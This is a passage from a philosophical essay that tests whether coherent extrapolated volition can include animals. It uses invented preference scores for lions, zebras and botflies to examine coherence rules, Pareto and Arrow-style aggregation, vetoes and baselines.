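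This last condition brings the conflict back. A lion that keeps many of its basic desires may well keep the desire to hunt, which is an important one for a lion. The AI could drop that desire and keep others, such as warmth and company, but then it would be choosing which of the lion's desires to keep based on how they affect zebras.

Moret expects the enhanced models to hold better justified ethical views because they know more and reason better. If so, even a lion's model would reason its way to some concern for zebras. The LessWrong article casts doubt on this by describing a machine that wants only paperclips and goes on making them after hearing every moral argument, without any mistake in its reasoning. A very intelligent lion might likewise go on hunting. The proposal depends on whether reason alone can give a creature new ends, which philosophers have disagreed about since at least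 Hume and Kant.

If Moret is right that reason leads every mind to much the same ethics, the conflict between lion and zebra shrinks. But it also matters less that the AI started with a lion, since a model of a zebra or a human would have reached similar conclusions. The lion might still contribute some knowledge of what a good life is like for a lion. If reason does not lead minds to similar ethics, the lion's extrapolated volition remains distinct and still includes eating zebras.

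### God-Emperors and suffering

Arbital warns that extrapolated animals might have "really damn weird preferences" that people would regret having included. In its example, animals outvote humans and choose a world where they rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals. When Arbital mentions volitions as alien as an ichneumonid wasp's, it is referring to intelligent species elsewhere in the universe, but the remark presumably applies to the wasp as well.

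The God-Emperors are invented, and no evidence suggests that squirrels tend toward anything like them, but the warning does not depend on those details. Human extrapolation starts from minds that already have some sympathy and some idea of fairness, and we have a rough sense of how people change as they learn. An extrapolated wasp, if it has wants at all, would start with neither sympathy nor an idea of fairness. We could not tell in advance whether its volition would be harmless or horrible.

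Moret accepts that the preferences may be weird but argues that they are unlikely to do great harm. Moret calls the desire to be free of intense, unbearable suffering "probably the strongest possible desire any sentient being can have", and so expects the victims' volitions to prevail over any terrible wish of an extrapolated predator.

The claim about suffering is plausible for mammals, though hard to test. Animals put up with some pain to get food or protect their young, but that shows little about pain they cannot bear. The claim is less certain for insects. Entomologists have seen a locust go on feeding while a mantis ate it, which is not how a creature in agony would normally behave. Insects may suffer in other circumstances, or their strongest wants may have nothing to do with suffering.

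Even if every sentient being has this desire, it is about the being's own suffering. The lion wants its own hunger to end and the zebra wants its own pain to end. Extrapolation would have to turn each of these into a wish that nobody should suffer, and the lion has no such wish to start from. Moret's argument does not depend on this change, because it relies on the victims' objections to the worst outcomes. Those objections give the zebra some protection, but the lion would still want to eat it.

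## Testing the wants of different species for agreement

Once the AI has extrapolated a lion's volition and a zebra's, it has to check whether they agree. Yudkowsky wrote a rule for this in 2004, with humans in mind. The rule depends on how many individuals want something, how strongly and how clearly, so the AI could in principle apply it to any creature that has wants.

### What raises and lowers coherence

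Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between extrapolated volitions, and counts it only where those volitions are free of spread and muddle. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they support their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less than clear opposition.

A majority may not be enough. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter an opposing preference that is minor and muddled but held by 60%. He gives no formula for weighing the number of people who hold a preference against its strength.

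The AI looks for coherence one question at a time. Arbital's example is a population that wants to avoid becoming paperclips but disagrees about pizza toppings. The AI can also work with predictions about a whole population. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition, even if it cannot predict any one person so reliably. He thinks this might be enough to act on.

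Animal species differ greatly in both their numbers and the strength of their wants. Zebras greatly outnumber the lions that eat them, but few wishes are stronger than a lion's wish not to starve, so a few lions might counter a large herd. Botflies may outnumber zebras, since one zebra can carry hundreds of larvae, but their wants are probably faint if they exist at all. None of these animals has a philosophy, so the strength of their wishes would have to come from emotion, and the AI would need some way to compare a lion's hunger with a zebra's fear.

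### Why "do this" needs more agreement than "don't"

Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. If the AI wrongly holds back, people are roughly where they were and can usually try again, but the result of wrongly going ahead may be permanent.

Yudkowsky describes the difference in terms of possible futures. The AI needs little agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures, but much more to steer humanity into such a range, because that closes off all other futures. As distance, spread and muddle increase, the case for doing something also weakens faster than the case for preventing something. He thinks an 80% chance that our remote future selves will treasure cheesecake may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

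The same would apply to a lion whose wants the AI had extrapolated a very long way. If that lion wanted zebras to live in peace, its wish could help stop somebody from exterminating zebras, but it would be a much weaker reason to end hunting.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, a wish needs more agreement the more futures the AI would close off by granting it. A zebra's wish not to be killed by lions sounds like a "don't", and it needs little agreement if the AI only has to keep one lion away from one zebra for an afternoon. Ending predation altogether counts as a "do this" and needs a great deal of agreement, because it would rule out nearly every future in which wild lions and zebras live as they do now. It would leave only a narrow range in which somebody protects the zebras and probably feeds the lions. Someone who sides with the zebra could fairly object that a death is no less bad for being common.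 Because the rule is based on how many futures are closed off, it favours leaving nature alone before anyone has asked what the animals want.

Yudkowsky worried that these rules might make it too hard to reach better ones, so he suggested that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the procedure. Adding lions and botflies to the base would make such a win even less likely.

### Goodwill adds up and hatred cancels

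Yudkowsky had a reason to expect humans to pass this test despite their quarrels. In his examples, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, so each side opposes what the other wishes on it. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes support the same outcomes, which he compares to photons reinforcing one another in a laser. If most hatreds cancel out, even a modest amount of general goodwill might decide the result.

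However, hatreds do not always cancel out. When many groups hate the same small minority, their wishes add up too. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to care about being nice. The others might then allow anyone with a computer to create minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the people who allowed it.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to correct people's factual mistakes, find better solutions to their problems, give less weight to impulses they wished were weaker, and leave out decisions they did not want their volitions to include. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that this traces all of humanity's moral disagreements to misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that people's best selves would reject. The objection goes a little too far, since Yudkowsky allowed that humanity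 might want nothing coherent. It applies much better to lions and zebras, whose conflict would continue however much information they had. The last two effects of extrapolation also depend on wishes about one's own wishes, which lions probably lack.

Another reason to expect humans to agree is that their minds are similar. Yudkowsky argues for this similarity in a 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. A complex feature of the brain depends on many genes. If it needs six, and each is present in 10% of the population, only one person in a million has all six (0.1⁶). Natural selection can hardly favour a combination that rare, so such features have to evolve one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before another that depends on it can spread. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) similarly argues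 that sexual reproduction shuffles genes too thoroughly for complex adaptations to differ much from person to person. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay replied that selection can preserve several variants of a trait if each does best while it is rare, so people may differ more than he suggests.

Even if the argument is sound, it covers only one species at a time. Lions do not breed with zebras, so nothing has kept their minds alike since their ancestors separated. They do share some very old features, such as hunger, fear and a mother's attachment to her young, but each mother is attached to her own young. A lioness hunts zebra foals partly because she is devoted to her cubs, so her attachment conflicts with the zebra mare's and the two cancel out.

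Some animals help others that are not their young. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats learned to open a small cage and free a trapped companion, though in later work they mostly helped rats of a strain they had lived with. In 2017 Robert Pitman and colleagues collected 115 accounts of encounters between humpback whales and killer whales. In many of them the humpbacks disrupted an attack, often on another species such as a seal. The humpbacks may simply have been responding to the calls of animals that also hunt their calves. Even if they felt sorry for the seal, they did not want the killer whale to eat it. Goodwill like Gandhi's can lead to agreement because it extends to both sides, and there is little evidence of that in any animal but humans.

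### The same want with different objects

Moret holds that every sentient being desires not to suffer, and the lion and the zebra still seem to share this desire. But the AI cannot count this as agreement yet, because each animal's desire is about its own suffering.

Philosophers have terms for this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that Derek Parfit called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Egoism has the same rule for everyone, that you should promote your own welfare, but it is agent-relative because that rule gives each person a different aim.

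The article illustrates this with a phone call that would make a friend happy. If your reason for calling is that it would make *someone* happy, you would have just as much reason to call a stranger who would enjoy it equally. If your reason is that it would make *your friend* happy, the stranger gives you no such reason. We can write the animals' wants in the same two ways, with *p* standing for any animal:

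- *p* wants *p* not to suffer.
- *p* wants no animal to suffer.

If we replace *p* in the upper line with the lion and then the zebra, we get two different aims, the lion's comfort and the zebra's comfort. In the lower line both animals have the same aim, because *p* no longer appears in what the animal wants. Nothing in the behaviour of lions suggests that they have this common aim.

Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), said much the same about happiness. Everyone wants to be happy, but "happiness" is only a shared name for rules that lead different people to do different things. His example is King Francis I of France, who supposedly assured Emperor Charles V that he wanted whatever his "brother Charles" wanted, when each wanted Milan for himself.

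Different aims can lead to the same choice. Two people who share a house and each want to stay dry will both vote to mend the roof, even if neither cares whether the other gets wet. If they have to share a small umbrella, the same wants put them in conflict. Kant gave little weight to this kind of agreement because he wanted a law without exceptions, and private aims coincide only by accident. An AI testing for coherence can accept such agreement, because it only has to find an outcome that all the animals support, whatever their reasons.

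Moret's argument about the worst outcomes relies on the victims' selfish objections adding up, which requires no sympathy between the animals. It helps much less when one animal suffers and another benefits.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that the AI considers four outcomes:

- **N**: Nature stays as it is.
- **P**: The AI protects the zebras, and the lions starve.
- **F**: The AI protects the zebras and feeds the lions on meat grown without animals.
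- **R**: The same as F, except that the AI also removes the botflies.

The scores below are invented. They show, from 0 to 10, how good each outcome is by the animal's own extrapolated volition. Each animal has its own scale, so we can compare a zebra's 8 with a zebra's 3, but not with a lion's 8. The lion has two rows because the evidence on predators does not settle whether it wants only food or also wants to hunt.

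| | N | P | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3 | 9 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Lion that wants food | 7 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Lion that wants the hunt | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Botfly | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The zebra scores F a little below P because nearby lions still frighten it in F. The lion that wants food does slightly better in F than in nature, since it eats every day and no zebra kicks it. The botfly gains whenever its host lives longer, and loses everything in R.

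If the lion wants food, all three animals prefer F to nature as it is (N). The zebra goes from 3 to 8, the lion from 7 to 8 and the botfly from 6 to 7. Each supports F for its own benefit, like the two people with the roof, and none has become any kinder. They still disagree about the best outcome, since the zebra would rather have P or R.

If the lion wants the hunt, F lowers its score from 7 to 5. It is well fed but still worse off, so it counters F, however much the zebra gains. The zebra and the botfly both prefer P to N, but P lowers the lion's score from 7 to 0 whether or not it wants the hunt.

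The botfly opposes R whichever kind of lion there is, because its score would fall to zero, from 6 in nature or 7 in F. The zebra would gain only 1.5 points by moving from F to R, and the lion would gain nothing. The AI could disregard the botfly's opposition if botflies had no wants, or perhaps if their wants were badly muddled. But if a botfly clearly wants anything, it presumably wants to keep living.

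The AI might not know whether the lion wants food or wants the hunt. Let *q* be the chance that it wants the hunt. If the AI moves from N to F, the lion gains 1 point if it wants food and loses 2 if it wants the hunt, so its average change is (1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 1 − 3*q*, which is positive when *q* is below one third. At 30%, the lion would gain a tenth of a point on average, and an AI that went by averages would choose F. Under Yudkowsky's rule the AI might not choose F, because the lion's volition has a large spread on this question, and spread weakens support for a change faster than it weakens opposition.

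Adding more species can also break the agreement. Some of a lioness's gut worms reach her in the flesh of her prey, so they could not reach her if she ate only meat grown without animals. If such a worm has wants, and scores N at 6 and F at 0, then it objects to F even when the lion is happy with it. The scores for F also depend on somebody keeping the protected zebras from multiplying until they run out of grass. Every animal the AI adds to the table could bring another objection, and the real table would have millions of rows.

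### What agreement between species depends on

The lion and the zebra can agree on F without any change in what they ultimately want, provided that the lion would accept meat without the hunt and someone can supply it. Extrapolation might reveal that the lion would accept the meat, but it can't supply any. Without F as an option, even a lion that wants only food has to choose between N and P, and it disagrees completely with the zebra.

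The animals might also agree on what they need to get anything else they want. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), the position paper that would hold AI to fixed minimum standards, argues that accuracy and competence help with almost any goal, much like the philosopher John Rawls's primary goods, which people want whatever else they want. Lions and zebras both benefit from strength, health and knowing where the other one is. But each wants these things for itself, and a strong, well-informed lion is more dangerous to a zebra, so agreeing on means does not resolve their conflict over the kill.

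Species are more likely to agree about common dangers. An asteroid that destroyed the grasslands would starve the zebras, then the lions, and kill the botflies along with their hosts. All of them would lose, so their selfish objections would oppose the same outcome. The AI would be keeping them out of a narrow range of futures, and the rule requires the least agreement for that. Lesser disasters divide them again. In a drought, lions may do well for a while because weak zebras are easier to catch.

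The lion would have to change much more to share the zebra's aim that no animal suffer. Kant thought concern for others had to come from reason rather than sympathy, because he could not assume that every rational being feels sympathy. He argued that if I make the pursuit of my own happiness a law for everyone, I have to include everyone else's happiness in it. He applied this to any being with reason and a will, which today's lions lack but a heavily extrapolated lion might have. Moret similarly expects better reasoning to lead to better ethics, and both views face the doubt about whether reasoning alone can give a lion new ends.

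More extrapolation could also make the animals' wants diverge. Stuart Armstrong makes this point about humans in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014). A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but if each could redesign the universe, one person's ideal world might be hell for the others. Armstrong concludes that coherence gets harder the further we extrapolate, and proposes combining people's wants before extrapolating them. A reply to the post suggests that the differences would shrink if the AI made people imagine living in these worlds in concrete detail. Combining wants first would do little for lions and zebras, whose everyday wants already conflict. The AI could extrapolate only their few common interests, such as avoiding the asteroid.

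In an online reply to a critic, Moret writes that Sentientist CEV would try to maximise coherence between the various volitions. This is harmless if it means searching for outcomes like F, but more doubtful if it means adjusting the extrapolation until the animals agree. Yudkowsky would let the AI try only a few settings, such as how far to extrapolate and in what order, and have it stop at the first adequate answer instead of searching for the most coherent one. He also wanted a person to check the result. The temptation to keep adjusting would be strong with a lion, because a lion extrapolated a short way eats zebras, while one extrapolated far enough might pity them. If the lion agreed with the zebra at only one of the many distances the AI had tried, that would be weak evidence that the lion wanted what the zebra wanted.

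## What an AI would do where the wants conflict

If the AI finds no coherence on whether lions may hunt zebras, it still has to respond in some way. It could do nothing, because every possible act has some opponent. It could set hunting aside and act on other matters. It could treat many outcomes as equally acceptable and pick any of them. Or it could stop and tell its programmers that the procedure has failed.

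Adding animals to the base raises two opposite worries. So many creatures could object that the AI might never act, even to cure a disease. Or the animals' wants might rule out so little that the AI would be free to do almost anything to any of them.

### Outcomes that the animals' wants leave open

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is undominated if no available alternative would be a Pareto improvement on it. The AI can identify undominated outcomes from each animal's own ranking alone, without weighing a lion's gain against a zebra's loss.

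The invented scores for the lion, the zebra and the botfly covered four outcomes: nature as it is (N), protecting the zebras while the lions starve (P), protecting the zebras and feeding the lions on meat grown without animals (F), and doing all that while also removing the botflies (R). The scores give these preferences for each pair:

| Choice | Zebra | Lion that wants food | Lion that wants the hunt | Botfly |
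|---|---|---|---|---|
| N or P | P | N | N | P |
| N or F | F | F | N | F |
| N or R | R | R | N | N |
| P or F | P | F | F | tie |
| P or R | R | R | R | P |
| F or R | R | tie | tie | F |

If the lion wants food, the Pareto test ranks only one of the six pairs, because all three animals prefer F to N. That leaves P, F and R undominated. If the lion wants the hunt, the test ranks no pair, so all four outcomes are undominated, including the one in which the lions starve.

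Much of this is due to the botfly. If botflies had no wants and the lion wanted only food, R would be a Pareto improvement on each of the other outcomes, and the AI would have a single answer. Agreement becomes rarer with each added party. If every animal's preference between two outcomes were a coin toss, three animals would agree on a quarter of all pairs of outcomes, and ten would agree on one pair in 512. Real wants are less random, since most zebras want much the same things, but the animals in a base with millions of species would probably agree on very little.

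### Treating a disagreement as a tie

The economist Amartya Sen described the Pareto-extension rule in 1969. Under this rule, one outcome is better than another only if it is a Pareto improvement. Any two outcomes that the Pareto test cannot rank are equally good, so the rule permits choosing either one.

"Equally good" has an odd meaning here. If the lion wants food, N and P are equally good, and so are P and F, yet F is better than N. Lengths don't behave like this, since two sticks that are each as long as a third are as long as each other. *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) shows the same pattern with three people and three options. Sen's rule is transitive for "better than" (if F is better than N and N is better than some fourth outcome, F is better than that outcome too) but not for "equally good".

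This rule would let an AI pick any undominated outcome. If the lion wants the hunt, the AI could leave nature alone, feed the lions, starve them or kill every botfly. It could choose P over F, and so starve the lions, because the zebra scores P one point higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Sen did not expect people to find the rule attractive.

Yudkowsky's essay doesn't support picking freely among disputed outcomes. The closest idea is an Arbital example in which someone can bring only one kind of juice for two people. They should bring a harmless juice that both people like. If there isn't one, they should find a juice that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and decide who wins by a coin toss or something similar.

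This gives much less freedom than Sen's rule, since the loser still gets a tolerable drink. By the same standard, F looks better than P even if the lion wants the hunt, because the lion scores F at 5 and P at 0. But to tell a lion that cares little from one that is starving, the AI has to consider how much the lion minds, which the Pareto-extension rule leaves out.

### How every animal gets a veto

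The AI might try a majority vote among the three animals instead. If the lion wants the hunt, the majority preferences form a cycle. The zebra and the botfly prefer P to N, the lion and the botfly prefer N to R, and the zebra and the lion prefer R to P. Arbital discusses a person with cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings, and suggests offering all three at once to see which one they take. The AI can't do the same with a lion, a zebra and a botfly, because they have no common mind to make the choice.

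The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Take any method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow asked that it should:

- work for every possible combination of individual rankings,
- produce a complete ranking in which both "better than" and ties are transitive,
- follow any preference that everyone shares,
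- compare two options only by how individuals rank those two, and
- not let one individual always prevail.

No method can do all of this. Sen's rule does everything except keep ties transitive. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, a paper that went unpublished for over forty years, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (2014) shows that if ties need not be transitive, the only methods available are what he calls "liberum veto" oligarchies. The name comes from the right of any single member of the old Polish parliament to block its decisions. In such an oligarchy, a certain group gets its way whenever its members all agree, and the method never ranks one option above another if any member of the group strictly prefers the other.

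Weymark's *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (1984) gives a short proof that also works for our three animals. Suppose that the smallest group able to settle every question by agreeing consists of the lion, the zebra and the botfly. A further option, D, is a severe drought. The lion ranks N first, then D, then P, since some lions survive a drought but none survive P. The zebra and the botfly rank P first, then N, then D. Any animals outside the group rank D above P.

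1. All three members prefer N to D, so the AI must rank N above D.
2. Suppose the AI sides with the zebra and the botfly and ranks P above N.
3. "Better than" is transitive, so the AI must also rank P above D.
4. Only the zebra and the botfly prefer P to D, so they have now prevailed over everyone else. Weymark shows that a group with this power over one pair of options has it over every pair.
5. The zebra and the botfly could therefore settle every question without the lion, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest such group has three members.

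The AI therefore cannot rank P above N, and the lion has a veto. If the method must also treat all individuals alike, the group has to include everybody, so every lion, zebra and botfly larva has a veto. Gibbard, quoted by Duddy and Piggins, wrote that such a society is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

Weymark also considers keeping full transitivity and letting the AI leave some pairs unranked instead of tied. Everyone still has a veto, and in our example the AI has the same undominated outcomes to choose from either way. The AI is permissive if it may pick any of them, and paralysed if it moves only to an outcome that it ranks above the present one.

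Not all of the theorem's assumptions suit animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a method for dividing a pie among selfish people need not allow for someone who wants a smaller slice. Similarly, the AI need not allow for a zebra that wants to be eaten. But ruling out such wants helps little, because ordinary ones produced the circle above.

More importantly, the theorem covers only methods that use rankings and ignore the strength of wants. Yudkowsky's coherence rule gives more weight to stronger and clearer wants, so a botfly with a faint, muddled want need not have a veto. This avoids the theorem only if the AI can compare the strength of wants across species.

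Duddy and Piggins describe a softer rule that uses only rankings. Under their proportional rule, one outcome is better than another to a degree roughly equal to the share of individuals who prefer it. A single objector can keep the degree below 1 but cannot reduce it to 0. With one lion that wants the hunt, 99 zebras and 100 larvae in each zebra, F is better than N to a degree of 0.9999. But R is better than F only to a degree of about 0.01, because the larvae outnumber the zebras a hundred to one. The rule favors the most numerous animals because it counts individuals instead of giving each one a veto, and somebody still has to decide how high the degree must be before the AI acts.

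### Nature as the baseline

An AI that acts only on Pareto improvements needs a baseline, which is the outcome if no agreement is reached. Nature as it is may seem like a neutral baseline, because the AI would then leave the animals as it found them.

If the lion wants the hunt, an AI that starts from N stays there. The lion keeps its best outcome, with a score of 7, and the zebra keeps its worst, with a score of 3. If the AI starts from P, it stays there too, because the zebra objects to N and F and the botfly objects to R. The lion then starves. The animals and their wants are the same in both cases, so which of them gets its way depends only on the baseline.

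The same thing could happen in a real park such as Yellowstone, which had no wolves in 1990 but had them again by 2000. Suppose an AI could change the park only with the consent of every elk and wolf there. If it had started running in 1990, the elk could have kept the wolves out, but if it had started in 2000, the wolves could have blocked their own removal.

An AI has sensible reasons to start from nature, since we know roughly how nature works and a mistaken intervention might do permanent damage. These reasons justify caution while the AI is unsure of the consequences, but they don't show that the lion has a better claim than the zebra. If the AI knew it could safely feed the lion and protect the zebra, it would have little reason for caution, but the lion would still have a veto.

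Inaction may not be permissible under other baselines. The online post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that may make only Pareto improvements on what would happen if one randomly chosen person decided everything. It argues that in a large group of humans, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will leave somebody worse off, so the AI would have no acceptable option. Among humans this probably takes a few people with extreme wishes, but ordinary lions and zebras already have irreconcilable wants. With nature as the baseline, the AI is always permitted to do nothing, but only because its designers chose that option in advance.

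### Setting the dispute aside

According to Arbital, when volitions cohere only partly, the AI should ignore the matters on which they don't. In its example, the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza toppings alone. If a volition could settle in several different places, Yudkowsky would have the AI keep acceptable futures open rather than choose between them.

An AI can ignore a disagreement about pizza because everyone can order their own, but if it ignores a conflict between a lion and a zebra, the lion can kill the zebra regardless of what the zebra wants.

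Keeping options open raises a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made. Humans can use the time to think and argue, but lions and zebras will not reach a decision however long the AI waits. Meanwhile, lions keep killing zebras, which ends those zebras' options. Waiting makes more sense when the aim is to preserve species rather than individual animals, since an AI that prevents both lions and zebras from dying out keeps almost every later arrangement possible.

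The AI would also find it hard to act on other problems without affecting the dispute between lions and zebras. Canine distemper, a viral disease, has killed many lions in the Serengeti. Although the AI wouldn't need to consider the virus's wants, zebras would have reason to object to a vaccine, because each lion it saved would go on to kill zebras. Refilling a waterhole would be a better choice in a drought bad enough to kill both lions and zebras, because both would gain.

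### Stopping and reporting failure

Yudkowsky insists that an early AI "does not guess". If a volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. An attempt that cannot work should "fail visibly and safely".

Yudkowsky uses "chaos" to mean too much spread and muddle, and the conflict between lion and zebra need not involve either. The AI might predict with complete confidence that the lion wants to eat the zebra and that the zebra wants to live. It would have nothing to guess about, so his instruction about chaos does not quite cover the case. He covers it in a different passage, where he writes that the AI should fail if none of the few ways of extrapolating he lets it try produces anything coherent, because humanity apparently does not want anything. Sentient beings taken together might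 not want anything either.

Arbital describes a procedure with more steps before the AI shuts down. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition, then extrapolates only the project's contributors and lets them approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a volition that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down safely. This procedure was meant for humans. If the extrapolation base included animals, the second attempt would remove the lion, unless extrapolation had given it some concern for zebras, and would probably remove the zebra too.

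Stopping is safer than picking an outcome at random, but it isn't neutral, because the lions go on hunting while the AI is off. The AI also calls its programmer, so if the lion and the zebra cannot agree, a human decides what to try next and both animals lose their say.

### Farming, building and curing disease

Humans would be in the base too, and much of what they do harms other creatures. If every animal had a veto, a tapeworm could block its own removal. The AI could not clear a field or build a hospital if a single vole would be worse off. Yet the same rule would protect existing slaughterhouses, because they are part of the baseline and their owners could veto closing them.

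Yudkowsky's coherence rule would be less rigid than a veto. Take a child with 300 roundworms in her gut, who strongly and clearly wants to be well. Suppose each worm has a 1% chance of having wants, and those wants would be a tenth as strong as hers. If the AI adds up all the wants, weighted by strength and probability, the worms' wants together count for 0.3 times as much as the child's, and it treats her. If the chance is 5%, they count for 1.5 times as much, and it doesn't. Yudkowsky may not have had a simple sum in mind, but any method that lets faint wants add up will depend on figures like these, which nobody knows.

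Eradicating a parasite would need more agreement than treating one infected child, because it rules out every future that contains the parasite. Diseases caused by viruses and bacteria are easier cases, because the germs almost certainly want nothing.

The rule would probably count against some farming practices that most humans accept. A pig in a cramped shed has a strong, clear want to get out, and a shopper's want for cheaper bacon is weak by comparison. Moret would presumably see this as a success.

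Growing wheat is a harder case. Ploughing and pest control kill mice, but people want to avoid starving as much as the lion does. Agreement may again depend on whether the AI can supply food in another way, and humans would probably accept a substitute more readily than lions would. Building houses usually threatens fewer vital interests, since people can often choose another site or move the animals first.

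The AI might also stop people from acting for themselves. Coherence governs only what the AI does, so a farmer could still plough a field even if the AI found too little agreement to plough it. But the mice's wish that nobody plough that field is a "don't", so the AI needs less agreement to act on it. With mice in the base, the AI might stop many farmers, though ending all ploughing would need much wider agreement.

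### Second thoughts about unanimity

Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem in the human proposal. In his second thoughts about the essay, he worried that the coherence rules might "require unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could improve them. He would accept compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules. If people have to compromise on everything, including whether to stop compromising, they can hardly ever stop. He wanted the starting procedure to contain no irreversible steps.

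A veto for every animal would be hard to undo, since abolishing the worms' veto would require the worms' consent. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the designers should leave out the veto and let a sufficiently strong win replace the procedure.

This answers the worry about paralysis but brings back the one about permissiveness. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent block, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. If the base included animals, then insects and worms might form such a block if numbers counted most, and mammals might form one if strength counted most. Either block could use a strong win to exclude the other.

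For the first step, however, he guessed that people would want the AI only to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the work to them. He also guessed that their volitions would be more likely to converge when the need was more obvious. For animals, first aid might include diverting an asteroid or refilling a waterhole. An AI that did only this could still act without being free to do as it pleased, but it would not stop lions from hunting zebras.

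Arbital (2016) uses the juice example in its reply to the fear that volitions might not cohere on any question. It argues that it would be very surprising if there were no way to help a large group of people, since you could at least give the starving ones pizza with a topping they like. A definition of helping that excludes this is a bad one. Similarly, if the AI finds no coherence anywhere, its designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate volitions and should reconsider it.

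This argument is persuasive as a case against a complete failure to cohere. An AI that could not refill a waterhole because some creature in the mud preferred it dry would clearly have a poor definition of help. But the argument applies less well to the lion, because the food a starving lion currently likes is zebra. Arbital accepts that volitions may fail to cohere on particular questions, and this could be one of them.

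The argument also leaves open what the designers should change. If including animals leads to failure everywhere, they could require less agreement or take the animals out again. They also can't keep trying until something works. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, and Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen, the attempt that finally passed would probably still have flaws that were harder to find.

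Moret would accept less agreement between human and animal volitions, as long as the AI gets them as close to full coherence as it can. The AI would then need to measure closeness, and counting the parties left better off is not enough. If the lion wants the hunt, P and F both leave the zebra and the botfly better off than in nature and the lion worse off, so the count is the same for both. But the lion starves in P and is only bored in F, so to tell them apart the AI has to measure how much the lion loses.

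## Settling the conflict by adding, bargaining or consent

An AI can reach a decision even when the animals disagree if it measures how much each one gains or loses. It could add up the scores, let the animals bargain, ignore any want that the animal it targets would reject, or choose as if it might turn out to be any of the animals. We can test each method on the invented scores for the lion, the zebra and the botfly. The AI's options are nature as it is (N), protected zebras and starving lions (P), protected zebras and lions fed on meat grown without animals (F), and F without the botflies (R).

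Most of these methods assume the AI can compare wants between animals. So far each animal has had its own scale, but we will now assume a point is worth the same to every animal. That may be roughly defensible for lions and zebras, which are both mammals and probably feel hunger and fear in similar ways, but it is a guess for a botfly larva. Bargaining requires weaker assumptions, because it compares each animal's prospects only with that animal's own alternatives.

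### Adding up the scores

Suppose there is one lion and each zebra carries one larva. The AI adds up everyone's scores and picks the outcome with the highest total.

| | N | P | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One zebra, lion wants food | 16 | 16 | 23 | 17.5 |
| One zebra, lion wants the hunt | 16 | 16 | 20 | 14.5 |
| Ten zebras, lion wants food | 97 | 160 | 158 | 103 |
| Ten zebras, lion wants the hunt | 97 | 160 | 155 | 100 |

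With one zebra, F wins whichever kind of lion it is. With ten, P wins and the lion starves.

The larvae score P and F equally, so only the zebras and the lion affect the choice between them. Each zebra scores P one point higher than F, because lions living nearby still frighten it in F. A lion that wants the hunt scores P 5 points lower than F, so the totals are equal at five zebras and P wins with six or more. A lion that wants food scores P 8 points lower, so the totals are equal at eight zebras. Fewer zebras are needed to outweigh the lion that wants the hunt because it gets less out of F.

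Real lions live among far more than eight zebras, and each lion may well kill more than eight a year. But the result depends on a small, invented difference, the one point by which a nearby lion lowers each zebra's score. If the difference were half a point, the turning points would double to ten and sixteen. They would also double if a lion's point were worth two of a zebra's. If the AI could keep the lions out of sight, so that zebras scored F as highly as P, then F would beat P for any number of zebras.

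The larvae also matter more than they seem to. If they had no wants, R would beat P and the lion would live, however many zebras there were, because the zebras and the lion both prefer R. If the AI had no meat to offer, two zebras would be enough for P to win and the lion to die, because moving from N to P adds 7 points for each zebra and its larva together and subtracts 7 for the lion.

### Many victims and many mild dislikes

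Moret relies on adding to answer the worry that predators' violent wants might shape the AI's goals. The outcomes that worry Moret most involve far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. If the AI consults the victims, an astronomical number of them would object, each on its own behalf.

Moret's AI would count new victims as soon as they existed, so it would almost certainly stop their suffering. Moret admits there would still be a tiny chance that predators' wants lead to disaster, but thinks nobody can reasonably demand certainty, and that leaving animals out is much riskier.

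This argument works well when the victims have strong wants and also outnumber those who would harm them. But a great many weak wants can add up to as much as a few strong ones. Critics of Moret's proposal illustrate this with an imaginary alien civilisation, much larger and older than ours, whose members mildly dislike the existence of other species. They would never attack us, because no individual alien cares enough and they cooperate badly. But there are so many of them that their combined dislike outweighs our wish to live, so an AI that adds up wants would kill us on their behalf. If each alien's dislike were a millionth as strong as a human's wish to live, just over a million aliens per human would be enough. Very numerous small animals could outweigh us in the same way.

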